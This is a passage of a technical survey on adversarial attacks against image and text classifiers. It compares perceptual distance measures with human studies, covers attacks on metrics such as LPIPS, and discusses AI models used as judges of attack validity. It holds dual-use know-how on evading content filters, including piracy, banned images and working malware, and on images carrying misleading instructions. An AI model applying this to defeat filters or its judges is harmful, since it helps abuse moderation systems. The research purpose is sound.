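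The test is deliberately coarse. Two images must look different if people give them different labels, but people can also see plenty of differences between images they label the same.

### Testing every pixel norm at once

Sen and colleagues looked for the point at which people first notice a change. They showed participants a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and let them strengthen a change step by step with the arrow keys until the picture looked just noticeably different. Participants could go back to the original at any time. The analysis covers only the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks. They spent about a minute on each of the 34 trials.

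The clever part is the choice of changes. If a change moves $s$ values by $a$ levels each, its norm is

$$\|v\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat image, either scattered at random or around the cat's eyes. Participants noticed the change at a median of 62 levels when the values were scattered and 37 levels when they were around the eyes. The choice of $p$ can't account for this difference, because two changes that affect equally many values would have to become noticeable at the same strength $a$ whatever $p$ is.

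Even more oddly, people noticed a change to a central square of the panda picture at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. At any given strength, the whole-picture change has a larger norm (or an equal one, for l-infinity), so judging by the norm, people should have noticed it at the same level or a lower one. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the edge of the square.

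Before the experiment, they surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of these did so because other papers had, and none of the rest gave evidence that the norms match human perception.

### How SSIM and LPIPS work

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of two images instead of single pixels. Let $\mu$ be the mean brightness in a window, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two windows:

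$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure, and the small constants $C$ prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. If a window's mean brightness rises from 100 to 120 and nothing else changes, the brightness factor is about 0.98 and the other two are 1, so SSIM hardly drops. Random noise lowers the structure factor because it disturbs the pattern.

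The scores for the Einstein photograph show where this helps:

| Change | Mean square error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| brighter | 309 | 0.987 |
| stronger contrast | 306 | 0.928 |
| blur | 308 | 0.641 |
| heavy JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 |
| random noise | 309 | 0.576 |
| slight rotation | 590 | 0.549 |
| slight shift to the right | 871 | 0.404 |

Unlike the mean square error, SSIM separates the first five versions. But it ranks the slightly shifted picture below the noisy one, although Wang and Bovik call the visible loss from the shift negligible. The striped picture is an extreme case because, after the shift, each window is almost the exact negative of the original. The covariance is therefore negative, and SSIM is close to −1, its lowest possible value.

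Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. The network has usually learned to classify photographs. At each position in a layer, it produces a list of numbers called activations. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, takes the difference between the two images, multiplies it by a set of weights, squares it, and averages over all positions. It then adds up the layers:

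$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_l \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{k=1}^{n_l}\sum_c \bigl(w_{lc}\,(a_{lkc}-b_{lkc})\bigr)^2$$

Here layer $l$ has $n_l$ positions, $a_{lkc}$ and $b_{lkc}$ are entry $c$ of the two images' scaled lists at position $k$, and $w_{lc}$ is the weight for that entry. Scaling removes the overall strength of the activations at a position and keeps their proportions. For example, if a layer has two activations at some position, the lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so their difference is zero. The list (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), and with weights of 1 its squared difference from (0.6, 0.8) is 0.08.

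LPIPS has weights fitted to answers from people who chose which of two distorted versions looked more like a reference image. With some networks, it predicts about 69 to 70% of such answers. For comparison, *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) reports about 63% for l2 and SSIM, and 73.9% for people predicting each other. In most of these comparisons, however, both versions are visibly distorted, so a measure that predicts the answers well may still be poor at predicting whether anyone would notice a faint change.

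### Which measure fits people best?

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested whether people notice the changes that attacks make to images. Online participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same or different. The altered images came from seven kinds of attack, including pixel noise, small spatial distortions and colour changes, each at three strengths. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

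LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, an older network, correlated with the share of "different" answers at r = 0.94. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS did better than the l2 norm. This is good evidence that LPIPS can measure very different kinds of attack on one scale, which pixel norms can't do.

However, the figure compares averages for whole attacks, not single images. Suppose half of the pairs in each attack were obviously different, the other half looked identical, and LPIPS gave every pair in an attack the same distance. The averages could still line up perfectly, but an attacker couldn't use LPIPS to predict which images would pass. The study also gave participants only a second per image, compared with about a minute per trial in the experiment by Sen and colleagues.

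Other studies support different measures. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) tested 18 measures against human judgement. In a laboratory, 18 people saw 360 attacked images next to the originals and graded the damage on a five-point scale from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". Most Apparent Distortion (MAD), which treats barely visible and obvious distortions differently, matched the grades best, with a rank correlation of 0.973. SSIM reached 0.939, while l-infinity, the most common measure in the attack literature, came last with 0.645.

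The l2 norm did surprisingly well, with a correlation of 0.958, and ranked the images slightly better than SSIM. This result can be reconciled with the Einstein photograph, because all six attacks add patterns of noise, and a larger amount of similar noise is usually easier to see. The norm fails mainly when comparing noise with other kinds of change, such as a shift. The images also ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than if they were all close to the limit of visibility.

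Sen and colleagues rejected SSIM, the pixel norms, and the earth mover's distance between the images' brightness values. The earth mover's distance ignores position, so scrambling a photograph's pixels would give a distance of zero. Of the measures they tested, the 3-norm varied least between just-noticeable images, but it still varied a good deal.

More recent measures use larger networks. DreamSim combines the outputs of three image models and compares two images by the angle between their combined outputs. According to *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023), it agrees with people 96.16% of the time on NIGHT, a collection of human choices between two variants of a reference image. DreamSim's designers tuned it on the same collection, where the task is again to choose the more similar image.

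| Study | What people did | Best fit | Also tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | strengthened a change until they noticed it | pixel 3-norm | other pixel norms, SSIM, earth mover's distance, features of one network |
| Fezza and colleagues | graded visible damage | MAD | l0, l2, l-infinity, SSIM and 13 others |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | said "same" or "different" after a short look | LPIPS with AlexNet | l2, SSIM, LPIPS with other networks |
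| Ghazanfari and colleagues | chose the more similar of two variants | DreamSim | pixel measures, LPIPS and other network-based measures |

These results don't establish one best measure, because the winning measures were never compared with each other under the same conditions. The two experiments that tested whether people notice a change matter most for the indistinguishable setting, but they don't show which measure is best either, because Sen and colleagues didn't test LPIPS.

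Not knowing the right measure can itself make a model harder to defend. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, construct a classification problem in which each input contains several encrypted copies of its label, each with its own very long key. The metric determines which copies the attacker may alter. A designer who knows the metric in advance can store the key to a copy that the attacker can't alter. If the attacker picks the metric after training, a model with room for only one key fails, because the attacker can pick a metric that allows changes to the copy the model can decrypt. The problem is artificial, but it proves that defenders can sometimes train a robust small model for any metric they know in advance, but not when the metric is unknown.

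### Attacks on the measures themselves

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so it is vulnerable to adversarial examples too. Kettunen and colleagues attacked it in two ways. First, they pulled an image as far as possible towards a completely different picture while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked very different from the originals. When LPIPS used the VGG network, their l2 distance was on average 16.2 times that of the noisy copy. Second, they raised the LPIPS distance while keeping the l2 distance small. Images that looked almost unchanged ended up 3.12 times as far from their originals, as measured by LPIPS, as two unrelated pictures typically are from each other.

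The first attack matters more for the indistinguishable setting. If a researcher limits an attack by LPIPS distance, the search may find a change that is obvious even though its distance is small. The human study by Laidlaw and colleagues is somewhat reassuring because two of its seven attacks searched within an LPIPS limit, and the correlation held with them included. But those attacks were designed to fool a classifier, not to make the change as visible as possible.

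Kettunen and colleagues propose a more robust version, E-LPIPS, which applies the same random shifts, flips, colour changes and size reductions to both images and averages the distance over many such transformations. An attacker then has to find a change that works under nearly all of them. Against E-LPIPS, the first attack reached only 3.0 times the distance of the noisy copy, and the metric still agreed with human choices about 69% of the time.

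Ghildyal and Liu (*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, 2023) tested a wider range of measures. They took 12,227 sets, each with a reference image and two distorted versions, in which everyone had judged the same version closer to the reference. They altered that version slightly to try to make the measure rate the other one closer. One attack, projected gradient descent, could change each value by at most about four brightness levels, and a second changed a single pixel. The last two columns include only the sets on which the measure matched people's choice before the attack.

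| Measure | Agreement with people before the attack | Reversed by gradient descent | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

When attacked with gradient descent, LPIPS with AlexNet kept the right order on only about 20% of all sets, compared with about 61% for l2. DISTS, another learned measure, kept it on about 72%, so a measure can learn from human judgments without being this fragile. E-LPIPS was less secure than its own tests had suggested. Images built to mislead ordinary LPIPS through small spatial distortions reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct choices, and 33% when Ghildyal and Liu added pixel noise. They judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible and didn't test this on other people.

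LipSim, the measure that Ghazanfari and colleagues developed, comes with a mathematical guarantee. They trained a network to imitate DreamSim, but built it so that its output never moves further than its input does in l2 distance. For any change $\delta$ to the first image, it follows that

$$|d(x_1+\delta, x_2) - d(x_1, x_2)| \le \|\delta\|_2$$

An attack with an l2 limit of 2.0 cut DreamSim's agreement with people from 96.16% to 0.93%, while LipSim's fell from 85.58% to 72.20%. The researchers could prove LipSim's robustness only for smaller changes. For 62.88% of the choices, they could guarantee that no change with an l2 norm up to 0.14 would reverse a correct answer, and for 11.18% that none up to 0.42 would. A change with a norm of 0.42 averages less than a third of a brightness level per value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

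The guarantee is also one-sided, since it prevents a tiny pixel change from producing a large distance but doesn't prevent two obviously different images from having a small one. A measure that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy the inequality. Because the guarantee uses the l2 norm, it also offers little for an image shifted by one pixel, which was one of the reasons to look beyond that norm.

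### Where an lp limit still makes sense

A sufficiently small lp limit guarantees that nobody will see the change, as Gilmer and colleagues accept. The clearest case is a change of less than half a brightness level at every value, which is erased when the image is saved as an 8-bit file. An erased change can't fool a model, so a practical attack has to change at least some values by more than this.

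The usual limit of 8/255 is too high to guarantee that a change goes unnoticed. In the experiment by Sen and colleagues, half of the participants had noticed the square on the panda by the time it differed by 6 levels. Most would have noticed an 8-level change to the square, which is within the limit, but not an 8-level change to the whole picture. Raising or lowering the limit can't separate these two changes, because they have the same l-infinity norm.

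Even a safe limit excludes some changes that people would miss. An adversarial example within the limit is certainly indistinguishable from the original, but a model that withstands every change within it may still fail on a rotation too slight for people to notice.

A researcher who studies a single kind of change can do better by calibrating the limit through tests with people. Laidlaw and colleagues did this by choosing small, medium and large limits for each attack so that each size was about equally noticeable across attacks. The l2 result from Fezza and colleagues suggests that such a limit can work well for noise. The researcher has to report the test's viewing conditions with the limit, and can't use it to judge other kinds of change.

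The other good use of pixel norms is as a benchmark. Two laboratories that measure the same pair of images will get the same l2 distance, whereas an LPIPS distance depends on the network and the weights. Pixel norms are also much easier to optimise. A program can bring an image back inside an l-infinity limit just by clipping each value, while Laidlaw and colleagues needed an approximate numerical search to do the same for LPIPS. Recent work on these norms includes *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) and *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026). An lp result is a sound basis for comparing two attacks or two defences under the same limit, but a claim that people can't see the changes needs to be tested with people.

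## Measuring whether the content survives

The content-preserving setting needs a pass-or-fail test for changed inputs, because a pirated boxing match either still shows the fight or it doesn't. A smaller change gets no extra credit, so a thin border and a thick one count equally if both fool the filter and viewers can still follow the fight.

A test that uses human judgement can still measure similarity rather than whether the content survives. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) puts people inside a decision-based attack. In each round, a program generated up to 20 candidates, a participant picked those that looked closest to the original, and the program used these to generate the next round. About ten such choices were enough to find a misclassified image. This method replaces the pixel norm with human perception, but it still rewards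 small changes. A participant would pick a slightly grainy copy over a photographic negative, although a pirate could use either.

### What to ask

How to test whether the content survives depends on what the attacker has to preserve. For an ordinary image classifier, that is the picture's class, so researchers can ask people to label both the original and the changed picture and check that the labels agree. Researchers need people's labels for the originals as well because people also make mistakes on unaltered pictures.

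Agreement on the class is too loose a test if the attacker must deliver one particular item, since a photograph of a different cat would pass. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), five annotators voted on whether the two images in each pair showed the "same item". The instructions allowed extra or missing accessories but not an excessively distorted object. The result depends heavily on the voting rule. If 80% of people would recognise the item, at least three of five annotators will say yes 94% of the time, but all five will do so only 33% of the time.

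The content of the compromising image survives if people who know the victim would recognise them. A researcher could show participants the changed picture and ask them to pick the person from a set of similar portraits. Showing the original next to the changed picture would make the test too easy, because participants could match the clothes or the background. For the boxing match, viewers could watch the altered stream and then answer questions such as who went down and in which round. Judging single frames isn't enough, because every frame can be clear in a stream that skips every other second.

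With malware, a tester can run the changed file on an isolated computer and check that it still does its damage, so no human has to judge whether the content survived. Running the file also catches changes that seem trivial but break the program, since one wrong byte can stop it from starting.

Some inputs need more than one test of whether their content survives. In *EST-PRM* (2026), researchers altered worked solutions to mislead models that grade reasoning step by step, and three experts checked a sample of 500. When the alteration added steps, 99.2% of the solutions kept their final answer, but only 96.4% still had valid reasoning.

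### Why a distance can't replace the test

Inverting an image's brightness replaces every value $v$ with $1-v$. The contrast in each window stays the same, but the covariance with the original becomes the negative of the variance $\sigma^2$. SSIM's structure factor is then

$$s = \frac{-\sigma^2 + C_3}{\sigma^2 + C_3}$$

Without the small constant $C_3$, SSIM's structure term between an image and its negative is exactly −1 wherever the image isn't completely flat. With the usual constant, a window with a standard deviation of 0.2 gets −0.98. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives −0.9964 as the term's lowest possible value.

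People have little trouble recognising negative images. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017), ten people sorted German traffic signs into 43 classes with the help of example pictures, not knowing that some of the signs were negatives. They sorted 98.5% of the ordinary colour pictures and 97.3% of the negatives correctly. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary pictures fell from 98.5% on such pictures to 12.7% on negatives. An attacker could cause this drop without any queries, because the transformation is the same for every picture.

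The example pictures probably helped the participants. Hosseini and colleagues note that only one sign in the set is an octagon, so people can identify it by its outline. The outline is enough to preserve the class, though not everything else in the picture. They also warn that inversion may change the correct label in collections with many closely related classes, such as ImageNet.

Small changes can do what inversion doesn't. The 7 and the 9 that Goodfellow found among handwritten digits are only 3.21 apart in l2 distance, so an attacker could turn one into the other with a change of that size. The negative of a digit in pure black and white is 28 away from the original, the largest distance possible for 784 pixels, and it still shows the same digit. The grey edges of real digits lower this figure slightly. A distance limit $r$ that accepted the negative of the 7 but rejected the 9 would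 have to satisfy

$$28 \lesssim r < 3.21$$

which is impossible. Choosing a separate limit for each picture, as one can when testing whether people notice a change, doesn't help, because both changed versions come from the same 7.

SSIM can also be high when the content has been lost. Researchers often convert colour pictures to grey before computing it, and *Understanding SSIM* includes pairs of visibly different colours that score about 0.99. Pure red at full intensity and pure green at about half intensity become the same grey. Recolouring a traffic light from red to green could therefore leave the score close to 1.

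*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) uses adversarial images of exercises to stop students from getting AI models to solve them. The altered exercises had an average SSIM of 0.58, about the same as the heavily compressed photograph of Einstein. Three annotators compared all 300 with the originals, without knowing which version was which. Excluding "unsure" answers, they found the same answerable content in both versions 97.8% of the time.

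A rule made for one kind of image can work better than a general distance. In another attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network, Gilmer and colleagues kept every pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit unchanged and allowed any change to the rest. The network misclassified every resulting image. The changes were so large that a distance limit wide enough to include them would also have included other digits. However, the rule rejects many harmless changes, such as turning the image into its negative, and for photographs someone would have to mark the background by hand.

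Text attacks have a similar problem with automatic similarity scores. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human raters judged that only 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsense. The automatic evaluation showed a different trend. The attack substituted words that a language model rated as plausible in context, which often include antonyms. The sample was narrow because nearly all of the texts targeted one adversarially trained model. *destroR* (2025) checks whether altered Bangla texts keep their meaning only with a similarity threshold, and acknowledges that the score can be too generous for very short texts.

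### The circularity problem

Gilmer and colleagues pointed out a circularity in automating the test. Some of the best automatic measures of content similarity in 2018 used deep neural networks, but one purpose of such a measure is to test how robust deep neural networks are.

The extreme case is a judge identical to the model under test. An attack counts only if the model gets the input wrong and the judge gets it right, which can't happen if they always give the same answer. The model would appear perfectly robust. In practice the two differ, but they may share some weaknesses. Let $s$ be the share of attacked inputs that fool the model and keep their content, and $b$ the share that fool the model but lose it. If the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the former and $w$ of the latter, the reported success rate is

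$$m = a\,s + w\,b$$

Suppose $s$ is 40% and $b$ is 30%. A good judge with $a$ = 90% and $w$ = 10% gives a reported rate of 39%, close to the true 40%. If half of the valid attacks also fool the judge, $a$ falls to 50% and the reported rate falls to 23%. A judge that accepts everything gives a reported rate of 70%.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest judging families of transformations instead of single images. Researchers would agree on several families that preserve content, train a model on some of them and test it on the others, so no network would have to judge each test image. But a family may preserve the content of most images and not all. For example, rotation by 180 degrees leaves a 0 intact but turns a 6 into a 9. People therefore still have to check a sample of the images.

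### Six attacks that look altered

Content preservation and an innocent appearance need separate tests, and a study of 346 people shows why. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, examined attacks that change an image without any pixel limit. Their definition of a successful attack, for an original that the model classifies correctly, has three conditions:

- most people's choice of label is the same before and after the change;
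- the model gives the changed image a different label;
- people rate the changed image as about equally likely to be unmodified as real images.

The label condition concerns content, but it is fairly weak. It compares only the most common label, so an image could pass even if 60% of people saw something else, as long as no other single label was more common. The rating condition is close to the non-suspicious rule, because participants judge each image without the original beside it.

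Fazlija and colleagues tested the rating condition with participants screened for colour vision and understanding of the task. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images served as attention checks. Participants gave 34,600 ratings in total. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if there is enough evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images lie within 0.2 points of each other. All six attacks failed this test. An ordinary significance test would not have answered the question, because a small study can fail to find a difference that exists.

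| Attack | How it changes the image | Success against the network | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | Altered images flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| NCF | recolours regions from a set of realistic colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
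| DiffAttack | edits a compressed representation with an image generator | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | generates an image close in meaning to the original | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
| ACA | searches among images that a generator can produce | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that two things differ, but these gaps are 5 to 14 times the permitted margin. They are averages, so some individual images may have looked real. AdvPP had the smallest gap, and participants who saw its images also became less sure about the real ones.

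This failure rules the attacks out if the attacker needs a non-suspicious input. A guard would probably realise from NCF's garish colours that something was wrong. Under the content-preserving rule, the colours don't matter if people can still recognise what the picture shows. NCF fooled the network far more often than the other attacks, so it may be the most useful of the six to a pirate, even though its images were the least convincing. The ratings can't confirm this, because they cover only whether an image looked modified, not what people saw in it.

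ACA may have the opposite problem. According to Fazlija and colleagues, its outputs are entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, though they usually show the main object in abstract form. Such an image might keep the label "lizard", but it would be useless to someone who has to post a particular photograph.

Automatic measures of image quality were a poor guide even to appearance. NCF ranked first on a score combining eight of them. TOPIQ agreed best with people, but its correlation with their ratings of individual images rarely exceeded 0.3.

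Fazlija and colleagues also gave the rating task to GPT-4o, a multimodal OpenAI model from 2024. Rating a full set of 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, versus about $293 for a human study. The model rated 95.8% of real images as real and flagged most of the altered images from four attacks, but it missed more than two thirds of AdvPP's images and well over a third of ACA's. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only as a first screen. Researchers could use it to reject obviously unconvincing attacks cheaply, but people would still need to confirm a good score.

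### Checking that the correct answer is unchanged

Several benchmarks from 2026 test models that make decisions about documents, tool requests or pictures. For these tasks, the content is whatever determines the correct answer. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, check this in stages:

1. Two outside AI models answer the changed question without seeing the correct answer, and both must get it right. GPT-5 mini does this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for text and with Claude Sonnet 5 for images.
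2. For edited text, GPT-5 compares the two versions and rejects any change to facts, names, quantities, conditions or intent, even if the answer is the same. It allows spelling errors that a reader can undo.
3. A person makes the final decision on every edited text, and people check that blurred or otherwise degraded images are still readable.

The comparison of meaning doesn't apply to changes in sensor readings, since the numbers are supposed to change. If an attacker writes misleading instructions across an image, the content counts as preserved only if both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 can find the right answer from what remains visible.

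One edit that passed changed "god awful" to "god aiful" in a film review. Readers can still tell that the reviewer hated the film, but Jev's classification changed from negative to positive. In an image task, the model had to count parcels weighing at most 0.7 kg, and the parcels were labelled 0.5 kg and 4.9 kg. A blurred version that clearly shows two parcels is still invalid if people can't read the weights.

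Across 1,332 text questions, at least one edit made Jev err on 69.7% of those it had answered correctly, but the rate was 36.6% when counting only edits after which both outside models still found the right answer. On one retrieval task, this restriction cut the success rate of a method that swaps words for supposed synonyms from 95.9% to 4.1%. That task is about negation, so changing a single word can easily alter which passage is correct. These attacks used Jev's probabilities to guide the search, but a decision-based attack would need the same checks.

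Requiring two models to accept a question lets fewer ruined questions through but rejects more valid ones. If each model wrongly accepts 10% of ruined questions and wrongly rejects 10% of valid ones, and their errors are independent, the combined check accepts only 1% of ruined questions but rejects 19% of valid ones.

### How far to trust an AI judge

Some of the rejections in *DecisionRobust* are probably mistakes. Lan and colleagues also tested images whose pixel values had changed by at most 8/255, which can hardly erase the answer to a question. These images made one model, Imajev-4B, err on 77.7% of the questions it had answered correctly. The outside models rejected about a fifth of these successful attacks, which lowered the checked rate to 62.8%. Either the change misled them too, or they couldn't answer the question in the first place. Either way, the checked rate understates how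 vulnerable Imajev-4B is.

People could measure this error by reviewing samples of both accepted and rejected inputs. Let $r$ be the success rate before the check, $m$ the rate after it, and $p_{acc}$ and $p_{rej}$ the shares of accepted and rejected successes in which people find the content intact. With one changed version per question, the corrected rate is

$$s = m\,p_{acc} + (r-m)\,p_{rej}$$

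The text results for Jev would give a corrected rate of about 41% if $p_{acc}$ were 95% and $p_{rej}$ were 20%, values chosen only for illustration. The human review in *DecisionRobust* covers only inputs that passed the outside models, so it can catch ruined questions but can't recover valid attacks that those models wrongly rejected.

A judge can also approve too much. To guard against this, *perturber* (2026) reports how much of the text changed alongside the AI judge's verdict on its meaning, since a high approval rate means little if the two versions are nearly identical. Formatting changes scored 1.00 for preserved meaning, and word-level changes scored 0.74. The amount of change is useful here as a check on the judge, but it doesn't determine whether the meaning survived.

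Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *S1-Evo* (2026), three AI models from different companies reviewed 400 successful attacks and found the correct answer unchanged in 96.75% of cases on average. But models trained on similar data may overlook the same altered detail, and their agreement alone can't rule this out. The GPT-4o results also show that a judge's accuracy can vary widely between attacks, so a human audit of a judge's verdicts on colour changes wouldn't establish how well it handles generated images.

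### Matching the measure to the setting

For each of the five settings, the table lists a suitable question and test, a common or tempting substitute, and how that substitute fails.

| Setting | Question for the observer | Direct test | Proxy | Known failure of the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Which of these is the original? | forced choice with the original at hand | lp norm, SSIM or LPIPS | a shift of one pixel can be a large change in an lp norm or SSIM, and attacks can fool LPIPS |
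| Content-preserving perturbation | Does this still show what the original showed? | people label the input, identify the person or answer the task's question | similarity score or AI judge | a negative scores badly, and the judge may share the model's errors |
| Non-suspicious input | Does this look like a genuine input? | people rate it among real inputs, without an original | image-quality measures or a multimodal model | quality measures ranked the least convincing attack first, and GPT-4o missed most AdvPP images |
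| Content-constrained input | Does this carry the required content or do its job? | people state what it shows, or a tester runs the program | distance from an existing example | spam drawn from scratch has no original, and working malware can differ in almost every byte |
| Unconstrained input | none | check only whether the system did what the attacker wanted | distance from an ordinary input | the limit excludes valid attacks such as random static |

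## Whether robustness in one setting carries over to another

The standard rules test a defence against changes up to a fixed pixel distance. An attacker who only has to preserve the content can go far beyond that distance, so a defence that passes has not been tested against most of this attacker's options. It would still be valuable if training against small changes also taught a model to ignore large ones that preserve the content.

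### A large change against a defence built for small ones

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over by using their background attack on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. The digits stood in for compromising images of a particular person, so the altered picture had to show the original digit clearly.

The attack counted a pixel as background if it was more than two horizontal or vertical steps from every pixel brighter than 0.7. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

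Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail because others had already defeated it with changes that were small under other norms. It also failed their random-lines test, which used only the network's predicted labels.

Training with a larger limit would not solve the problem. In the l2 norm, a limit large enough to include a white background would also include other digits, as Goodfellow's 7 and 9 show. In the l-infinity norm, turning even one background pixel from black to white is a change of 1, but a limit of 0.5 is already too large. A grey image with every value at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every possible image, so a network that withstood all changes of that size would have to label the grey image both a 3 and a 7.

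### Keeping the old answer when the content has changed

A model can also err by ignoring a small change that matters. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that assigns every image the same label. This classifier is useless, but it is perfectly robust under the usual definition because no change to an image can alter the label.

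A more realistic example is a network that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This step erases most small changes, but it can make a 1 and a 4 identical, for instance if the extra strokes of the 4 are a grey just below 0.5.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such inputs invariance adversarial examples. With $f$ for the model's label and $c$ for the true one, the conditions are

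$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad c(x') \neq c(x), \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon$$

To make them, the researchers slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, picked the one closest to the original, and changed the original to look more like it. One researcher also edited some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

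The automatic attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images when it minimised the number of changed pixels, and successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. It succeeded on 21% with an l-infinity limit of 0.3 and on 37% with a limit of 0.4. Editing by hand with the 0.4 limit succeeded on 88%.

The next table shows how often several networks agreed with people's new labels. All of them labelled 99% of the unaltered digits correctly.

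| Network | About 26 pixels changed | l-infinity change of 0.3 | l-infinity change of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, l-infinity limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| trained by the same method, l2 limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The defence that failed the background test also failed here, within the limit it was trained for. The sample at 0.3 is small, but the undefended network did better than every defended one on all three kinds of change.

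Another network came with a proof that it labels at least 87% of test digits correctly under any l-infinity change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network keeps its original answer, which is wrong for many of these images.

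Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing limits. Networks trained with larger limits agreed with people less often about the altered digits. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 was already worse than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more.

### Why no limit avoids both errors

The trade-off depends on the smallest change that turns an image into a recognisable member of another class:

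$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : c(x+\delta) \neq c(x)\}$$

A harmless change to an image $x$ can be larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, as with Goodfellow's 7 and a white background. In that case, a model trained against perturbations up to a limit below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ may still fail on the harmless change, and a model that keeps its answer beyond $\varepsilon^*(x)$ will misclassify the image from the other class.

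The conflict would disappear under a distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But anyone with such a distance could classify a new image by finding which of several labelled examples, one per class, is closest to it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding this distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their result is a more precise version of the circularity that Gilmer and colleagues noticed.

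These experiments used MNIST because networks can withstand fairly large changes to its images. In a natural photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an l2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They expect the trade-off to appear on such pictures once models become robust enough. At a limit of 8/255 it may still be minor, although they suspect some CIFAR-10 defences built for 32/255 are already too insensitive to changes in the image.

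A filter that ignores too many changes to a picture would help a content troll, who can choose any banned picture to post. The troll could start from a picture the filter allows and paint something banned into it, keeping the change small enough that the filter still allows the picture. A pirate needs the opposite error, in which the filter changes its answer although the content is the same. A defence that makes the filter ignore more changes could therefore make the pirate's work harder and the troll's easier.

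### Training against more kinds of change

A defender can train against several kinds of attack instead of raising one limit. Laidlaw and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on CIFAR-10, using l-infinity noise, l2 noise, small spatial distortions and colour changes. At each step, the first method trained the network on one attack chosen at random, the second minimised the average loss over all four, and the third used whichever attack caused the highest loss.

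They also developed perceptual adversarial training, which keeps the training formula of Mądry and colleagues but replaces the l-infinity ball with all images within a certain LPIPS distance of the original. Because LPIPS puts different kinds of change on one scale, a single limit can cover both noise and spatial distortions. LPIPS can use the activations of the network being trained or those of a separate AlexNet.

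The table gives accuracies. "All four" is the share of images that a network classified correctly under all four attacks, and the last column gives accuracy under an attack that searches within an LPIPS limit.

| Training | Unaltered | l-infinity | Spatial | All four | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
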